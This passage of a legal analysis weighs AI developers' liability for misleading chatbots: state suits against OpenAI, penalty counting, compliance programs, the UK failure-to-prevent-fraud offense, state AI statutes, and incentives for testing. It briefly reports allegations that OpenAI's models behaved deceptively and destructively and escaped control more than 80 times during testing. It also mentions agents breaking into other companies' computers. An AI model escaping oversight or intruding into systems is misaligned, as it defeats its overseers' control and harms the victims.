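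The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control. The state does not base this allegation on false answers that ChatGPT gave users. As evidence of knowledge, it alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, broke its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

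California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without proof of intent, so the state may not have to prove whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. That distinction would matter in a fraud case, but here it would mainly affect the size of the penalty.

### OpenAI's answers and the likely defenses

OpenAI has said it takes the states' concerns seriously. When a coalition of attorneys general began investigating it in June, a spokesperson said the company was cooperating and worked every day to bring AI's benefits to people "in a responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After the October suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

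OpenAI's legal arguments are clearer in private lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a man who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is a good argument against liability for a particular user's crime, but it is much less useful against a state's complaint about general advertising, because the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI foresaw any one conversation.

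Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT is not a product. If courts agree, strict product liability will not apply. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) gives this argument some support. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go forward where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A claimant who blames a training method that rewards guessing is closer to challenging a design than one who objects to a single false sentence.

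Disclaimers are the most obvious defense to a claim of deception. OpenAI can point to its warning that ChatGPT "can make mistakes", and similar warnings helped it defeat a radio host's defamation claim in Georgia. But the reader in that case had seen the warnings and doubted the answer. A state would ask how ordinary consumers understood the advertising, and under the FTC's policy statement, fine print may not correct a misleading headline. A buyer of the medical chatbot also wouldn't learn from a general warning that one answer in 50 contains an invented claim.

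The First Amendment probably won't help OpenAI much in defending its advertisements, because it doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. How it applies to a chatbot's answers is less certain. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the university shooting has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use free speech as a defense. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if other courts hold that it is, they would still have to decide how much protection a false answer deserves when a company sells it as medical information.

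OpenAI could also raise Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defense. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It would not cover OpenAI's own advertisements. For ChatGPT's answers, the company could argue that the information came from its training data or the user's question. That argument is plausible if a chatbot accurately repeats a false claim from a web page, but much weaker for a hallucination, since nobody else provided an interaction that the model made up.

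The courts have made little progress on these questions in Florida's case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, without addressing whether OpenAI had deceived anyone (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). As of early December, no decision on that request had been reported.

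### What the developer could owe in Florida

Suppose the medical chatbot's developer advertises it as "reliable" for a year, 5% of its answers go to people in Florida, and a court decides that the advertisement is deceptive. Florida could then obtain penalties only by proving that the developer acted willfully.

The state would not need an email telling the marketing writer about the 2% error rate. The developer had measured that rate, and a reasonable company would have compared its advertisement with its own test results. If the developer had never tested the chatbot, the state could argue that it should have known anyway, since one pharmacist could have estimated the error rate in two weeks. Avoiding the test would therefore protect the developer much less than it does under fraud law. The developer's best reply is that a company must have had reason to know its conduct was deceptive,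 and that many careful people would call a product with a 2% error rate reliable.

The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. The numbers of buyers and viewings below are invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number in a year | Maximum at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each day it appeared | 365 | $3.65 million |
| Each Floridian who bought a subscription | 4,000 | $40 million |
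| Each answer to a Floridian that contained an invented claim | 18,250 | $182.5 million |
| Each time a Floridian saw the advertisement | 200,000 | $2 billion |

The developer would argue for the first row, because Florida's penalty applies to a "method, act, or practice" and running one advertisement looks like a single practice. The state would reply that a $10,000 penalty would be too small to matter to a company with thousands of customers, and that each buyer was a separate victim. Counting buyers seems the most sensible compromise, because it reflects how many people the advertisement may have influenced without counting repeat views by the same person.

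These totals can become large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California case over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court reduced this to about $302 million by removing the penalties for sales representatives' conversations, because the state had not proved what the representatives said.

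Florida would face the same problem if it counted the chatbot's false answers. The 18,250 figure is an estimate based on the error rate the evaluators found, and nobody has identified the individual false answers. Pharmacists could solve this by checking a sample of the answers in stored conversations, or even all of them, which would have been impossible with unrecorded sales talk. The state would still have to show that the invented claims were likely to affect what users bought or did, and some would be too trivial to do so.

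Counting each false answer would also shift the state's case from the advertisement to the model's output. The developer could have corrected the one claim in its advertisement in an afternoon, but there may be no available fix that removes every error from the model's answers. A judge could take this into account, because $10,000 is only a maximum. At $100 for each false answer, the penalty would be $1.8 million. Evidence about what managers knew would be most useful in choosing the amount. A judge would have good reason to set a higher amount if the head of product had seen the 2% figure and kept the advertisement running, and a lower one if the company had corrected the advertisement the same week.

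## Compliance programs as a defense

A developer that corrects a false advertisement on the day it learns of the problem probably has a compliance program, meaning the rules, training, checks and reporting channels that a company uses to keep its employees within the law. A program can affect whether a court finds the company liable, whether a prosecutor charges it, and what penalty a judge sets. In US criminal law it seldom prevents liability, but it can do a lot to avert charges or reduce a fine.

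### The purchasing agent who disobeyed

Hotels and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions to the city. It asked suppliers to contribute 1% of their revenue from member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from those that didn't pay. This was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. At one of the hotels, run by Western International Hotels, the manager and his assistant testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The agent admitted threatening a supplier anyway because he was angry with its representative.

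In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), named after another defendant, the Ninth Circuit upheld Western's conviction. It held that under the Sherman Act a company is generally liable for what its agents do within their jobs, even against company policy and express instructions. The court reasoned that owners press managers for profits, that employees under such pressure are unlikely to take seriously general instructions to obey the law, and that the company keeps the proceeds. Western could not escape liability by issuing instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

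Courts have generally not allowed a company to defend itself by showing that it enforced its instructions to employees. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), a case about a ship's crew that dumped oily waste at sea, the Second Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the company lacked an effective compliance program. It accepted only that a program might help a jury decide whether an employee had acted within the scope of his job.

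*Hilton Hotels* concerned a crime that did not require specific intent, and the Ninth Circuit said companies are more readily liable for their agents' crimes under such statutes. The case is therefore weaker authority for wire fraud, which does require specific intent. Still, a US developer whose marketing writer knowingly published a false claim should not expect its written policy against false claims to prevent a conviction. The policy would be more useful in a negligence case, where evidence that the company enforced it helps show reasonable care.

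### The decision to charge

Prosecutors can decline to charge a company that a jury would probably convict. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to consider whether a compliance program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They should assess the program as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they make the charging decision, so improvements made in between can help the company. They can also credit a program that focused on the biggest risks, even if it missed the offense.

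Under the guidance, prosecutors may ask whether a company monitors its AI for reliability, how it limits unintended consequences in its commercial business, and what "baseline of human decision-making" it uses to assess the technology. The medical chatbot's developer might answer the last question by comparing the 2% error rate with the rate at which pharmacists give wrong answers. But a high error rate is not itself a crime, so these questions matter only if prosecutors already have an offense to charge, such as a dishonest advertisement.

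The Justice Department's March 2026 policy for all criminal cases gives companies a reason to look for offenses. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that a company that reports its own misconduct may avoid charges entirely. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, a company that cooperates and fixes the problem but doesn't qualify for that outcome, for instance because its report did not count as voluntary, can usually still get an agreement not to prosecute, with a penalty reduced by 50% to 75%. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that fixing the problem includes finding its root cause and disciplining employees.

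A developer can report only what it has discovered. If it learns from a routine review that the writer had seen the 2% figure, it can report this to prosecutors before anyone else does. If nobody reviews advertisements, prosecutors may hear about the figure from a former employee, and the developer will have lost its best chance of avoiding charges.

In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* points out that the memo creating it imposes no compliance duties on companies. But a department official said prosecutors should make sure companies have "vigorous internal controls" so that the technology behaves as intended. A developer under investigation could reasonably expect prosecutors to ask about its controls.

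### What a program is worth at sentencing

If a court convicts a company, the US Sentencing Guidelines recommend a range for the fine. Judges must consider the range but do not have to follow it. To calculate the range, they start with a base fine, which usually depends on the seriousness of the offense and the money gained or lost, and multiply it according to a culpability score.

Every company starts with five points. It gets up to five more, depending on its size, if senior people took part in the offense, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it. Past offenses and obstruction can add more. An effective compliance program subtracts three points. Cooperating and accepting responsibility subtracts two, or five if the company also promptly reported the offense.

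Suppose the chatbot's developer has 250 employees and pleads guilty to fraud over its advertisement. It did not report the offense, but it cooperates and accepts responsibility. The base fine is $2 million.

| Circumstances | Culpability score | Multiplier | Recommended fine, before any statutory cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a junior writer was involved, and the program was ineffective | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $1.2 million to $2.4 million |
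| Only a junior writer was involved, and the program was effective | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $100,000 to $400,000 |
| The head of product was willfully ignorant of the fraud | 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 | 1.2 to 2.4 | $2.4 million to $4.8 million |

An effective program would reduce the top of the range by $2 million. The developer would usually lose that credit if the head of product had been willfully ignorant, even if the program looked good on paper.

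The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received sentencing credit for an effective compliance program. The number may be low partly because prosecutors did not charge companies with good programs, but a company that reaches sentencing will probably still struggle to persuade a judge that its program worked.

### The UK offense of failing to prevent fraud

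In the UK, a company's precautions can prevent a conviction. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* makes a large organization guilty if an associated person, such as an employee or agent, commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or someone to whom that person provides services on its behalf. According to the Home Office's *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA*, prosecutors do not have to show that managers ordered or knew about the fraud.

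The offense has been in force since September 1, 2025. Gepp Solicitors' *Failure to prevent fraud* explains that it covers organizations meeting at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. Kennedys' *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* notes that it can also cover a smaller subsidiary of a large organization.

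According to Miller's *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (2025), a company can defend itself by proving either that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* describes procedures a company can use, including risk assessment, training and monitoring. A company that never assessed its risks would rarely be able to argue that having no procedures was reasonable.

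The rule would change the result for a junior writer who reads the evaluation team's report and then publishes the word "reliable". Suppose the developer has 300 employees and a turnover of £50 million, and the writer dishonestly hopes to sell more subscriptions. Under the senior-manager rule, the company would not be guilty of the writer's fraud, because he is too junior. It could still be guilty of failing to prevent that fraud unless it proved that its procedures were reasonable. A requirement that an evaluator approve every claim about accuracy would be good evidence for the defense if the company enforced it.

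The offense does not require a guilty senior manager, but a person must still have committed fraud. The writer in the original example honestly believed the advertisement, so he committed no fraud for the company to prevent. The same problem arises with the chatbot's 1,000 invented claims a day, because a model is not a person who can commit fraud.

### A proposal for AI-caused harm

Slabe proposes an offense that would remove this requirement. The proposal, published in Tech Policy Press in August 2026, responds to incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers during testing. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. They would not have to prove anyone's knowledge or intent. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable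 precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

Slabe calls this "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". The company would have to prove that it took care, on the theory that it holds the evidence. The proposal draws on the UK fraud offense and on two US Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). In both cases, the Court upheld a senior officer's conviction without requiring proof that he took part in his employees' violations or knew about them. An officer could defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

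Slabe prefers this to Diamantis's suggestion of treating an AI as an employee, partly because ordinary attribution rules ignore the quality of a company's safeguards. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express and could deter useful work.

The proposal would apply more easily to a hacked computer network than to misleading chatbot answers. Suppose the threshold is $500,000 of financial loss, and 1,000 users each spend an unnecessary $600 because a chatbot invented a drug interaction. Their losses total $600,000, but each user's loss is far below the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether to combine separate losses, much as courts must decide whether to combine employees' knowledge. It would also have to specify how prosecutors could prove causation when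 users might have checked the answers.

The offense would still fit the chatbot case better than fraud does, because a court would examine the developer's tests and safeguards without pretending that someone intended each false answer. The main drawback is that a company could be guilty of a crime for carelessness and would have to prove that it was careful, which gives it less protection than a defendant usually has.

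### Texas: credit for finding the problem

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, provides defenses for companies that test their AI, but it prohibits little that concerns misleading answers. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Other provisions cover constitutional rights and certain sexual content. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes the law as banning only a few intentional harms but giving the state wider powers to investigate. An AI system that made up a drug interaction would not violate the law if nobody intended the error.

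Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation after receiving notice. If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

Under the Act, a defendant also "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation through certain means, including feedback from other people and testing such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework. The Act names the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The profile lists "confabulation" (hallucination) among the risks that companies should manage.

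The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act mentions the NIST framework only as a condition for relying on an internal review. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* instead treats compliance with the framework as a defense by itself. Under the statute's wording, a company that followed the framework but learned of a violation from a newspaper would have a doubtful claim to this defense.

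People usually know what they intend, but a company whose employees don't share information could need a test to discover a violation that requires intent. Suppose an engineer secretly trains a chatbot to encourage violence, and a testing team finds out. The engineer's intent might count as the company's, but the team's discovery would give the company a defense.

However, the defense, read literally, does not require the company to fix what it found. The company could discover the engineer's work through red-teaming, leave the chatbot running and still argue that it was not liable. A court might reject that reading because one of the statute's stated purposes is to protect people from known risks. A legislature could avoid the problem by protecting only companies that act on their discoveries.

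These defenses apply only to lawsuits under the Act's enforcement section. Texas sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, so the Act's defenses cannot defeat that suit. The attorney general can also use the Act to ask a company for a system's known limitations and the measurements the company uses to evaluate it. A developer's tests could therefore protect it under the Act but provide evidence against it in a different lawsuit.

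### Colorado and California: two weaker protections

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions. It included a stricter version of the Texas defense, which would have required a developer to discover a violation, fix it and otherwise comply with a recognized framework. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that critics considered the law too complex and burdensome, and that the AI company xAI sued to block it.

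Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. Complying with it is no defense to violating other laws. Companies have 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, but they can lose that chance if they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires in 2030. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

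The law largely excludes chatbots that only provide information, if nobody markets them for the decisions it covers and their terms prohibit using them for those decisions. It would probably not apply to the medical chatbot as sold to the public. If the developer adapted the chatbot to help an insurer decide claims, it would have to tell the insurer about "known limitations" and "known risks". A developer that had never tested the system would have fewer known limitations and risks to disclose.

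The law does not specify whose knowledge makes a violation "knowing." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to limit "knowing" and "repeated" violations to systemic or uncorrected failures. The state had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but the Chamber objected that this promise was not binding. As of October, the draft rules kept the January date, although a court order in xAI's case could delay enforcement.

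California considered a much stronger protection and then abandoned it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (April 2025) described a bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private organization had certified. Plural Policy summarized another version, which would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

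The version signed in September 2026 provides neither. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit performed under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This version is the most sensible of the three for a product that changes often. A chatbot might pass an audit in January and become much less accurate after an update in March, and immunity based on the January audit would then make little sense.

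A company that changes its model to comply with one law may break another. The FTC warned in a proposed policy statement that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with certain state laws could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The warning seems less relevant to a change that only makes medical answers more accurate.

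### When testing creates evidence against the tester

All these rules affect whether a company wants to look for its own mistakes. The law professor Jennifer Arlen analyzed this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When a company is strictly liable for its employees' crimes, monitoring them deters some crimes because employees are more likely to get caught. But it also makes the authorities more likely to discover the remaining crimes and punish the company for them. If the second effect is larger, liability can discourage the monitoring it was supposed to encourage.

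A company's expected fines are the number of crimes, times the chance that the authorities discover each one, times the fine per crime. If employees commit 10 frauds a year, the authorities discover 10% of them, and the fine is $1 million each, the company's expected fines are $1 million a year. Now suppose the company monitors its staff, which deters four of the frauds but creates records that help the authorities discover half of the other six. Its expected fines rise to $3 million a year, and it must also pay for the monitoring.

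Arlen considered other rules that might correct this incentive, including reduced penalties for companies that police themselves and a privilege that would keep their findings out of court. In the example, cutting the fine to $300,000 for a company that monitors would lower its expected cost to $900,000. Monitoring would then save the company money if it cost less than $100,000 a year.

The incentive to avoid testing could be even stronger for an AI developer. Fear of an audit may deter an employee from fraud, but measuring a model's errors doesn't reduce them unless the developer uses the results to improve the model. The developer has a report of the errors as soon as the test ends, while any improvement may come months later or not at all.

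The argument is weaker where ignorance gives a developer little protection, as under negligence law, the FTC's rules on advertising claims, and the doctrine of willful blindness. Testing creates the most legal risk for a developer when a legal claim requires actual knowledge and someone who can correct a false statement learns of a test result but does nothing.

### Three ways to protect useful testing

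A developer could respond by keeping test results confidential. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The developer could ask its lawyers to commission the accuracy test, but a court might refuse to protect the report if the report's main purpose was to improve the product. If the developer later cited the test to show that it was careful, it would probably have to disclose the results. Secrecy could also keep the 2% figure from the marketing writer, who most needs to see it.

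US lending law has a more promising version. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination can keep the results from regulators and borrowers, as long as it takes appropriate corrective action when the test reveals a probable violation. The protection covers tests that produce new information, such as having people pose as loan applicants. A similar rule could protect a developer that found the 2% error rate, corrected its advertisement and worked to reduce the errors.

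Such a privilege would hurt customers the chatbot had already misled. They could hire a pharmacist to measure the chatbot's error rate, but the result would not prove what the developer had known a year earlier. A narrower rule might let them use the report to prove that an answer was false or that they deserved compensation, but not to obtain extra damages from a developer that had promptly fixed the problem.

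A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets certain conditions. The repealed Colorado defense had better conditions than the Texas one, because it would have rewarded companies for correcting problems as well as finding them. A safe harbor can still fail if its standard is too easy to meet. For example, a developer might follow every step of a general framework, record hallucination as a risk and decide to accept it.

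Mandatory testing stops developers from choosing to remain ignorant of errors, but it gives them a reason to choose easy tests. Suppose 80% of questions to a chatbot concern common drugs, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the rest concern rare drugs, with an error rate of 8%. The overall error rate is 2%, but a developer that tested only common drugs could truthfully report 0.5%. A useful law would have to require developers to test a representative sample of questions and let an outsider check the sample.

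For medical chatbots, it is probably best to require testing and reduce penalties for developers that promptly correct the problems they find. Full immunity would go too far, since a developer can profit from a product while its errors harm users. For less dangerous uses, where a legislature may not want to require tests, a privilege conditional on correcting problems could be enough.

### A real program at the example developer

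Any rule that rewards compliance also gives companies a reason to merely appear compliant. The developer could write a policy on accurate advertising in an afternoon, train everyone in an hour and never check whether anyone followed it. A court or prosecutor would therefore have to look at what employees did.

| Part of the program | A paper version | A version that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising claims | A policy tells writers to be accurate | An evaluator must approve claims about accuracy and has rejected some |
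| Test results | Evaluators put a report in a shared folder | A named manager must answer each serious finding within a week |
| Releases | Staff can "raise concerns" | An error rate above a set limit stops a release unless an executive approves an exception in writing |
| User complaints | Support workers close each complaint separately | Software counts them, and a pharmacist investigates repeated errors |
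| Executive pay | The head of product's bonus depends on how many users return | The bonus also depends on reducing errors |

A compliance program needs resources as much as rules. If the company produces 40 advertisements a month and each takes two hours to check, checking them all takes 80 hours. A company that assigns this work to an evaluator with five spare hours a month has designed a program that will leave most of them unchecked. The evaluator also needs the authority to stop an advertisement that the head of product likes.

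A prosecutor could test the program by following one error through it. Suppose evaluators discover on March 1 that the chatbot invents an interaction between two common drugs. In a working program, a manager would see the finding that week, engineers would try a fix, and someone would test it and check whether any advertisement had become misleading. A single missed deadline would not make the program fake, but if 30 serious findings received no answer in a year, the one-week rule would appear to exist only for show.

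The most persuasive evidence that a compliance program works is a case where the company gave up something it wanted because of the program. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of a working release process than a published promise to consider safety. A smaller developer might point to a launch it delayed by a month, or a profitable slogan that an evaluator rejected. A record with no rejections could mean that the writers were unusually careful, but a prosecutor would want to check their drafts to see whether that was true.

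A working program would also deprive the example developer of its best defense to fraud, the writer's ignorance. The evaluator would compare the word "reliable" with the 2% figure and send the slogan back. If the head of product then overruled her in writing because the slogan was selling subscriptions, a claimant would have a dated document showing that a named executive knew of the problem.
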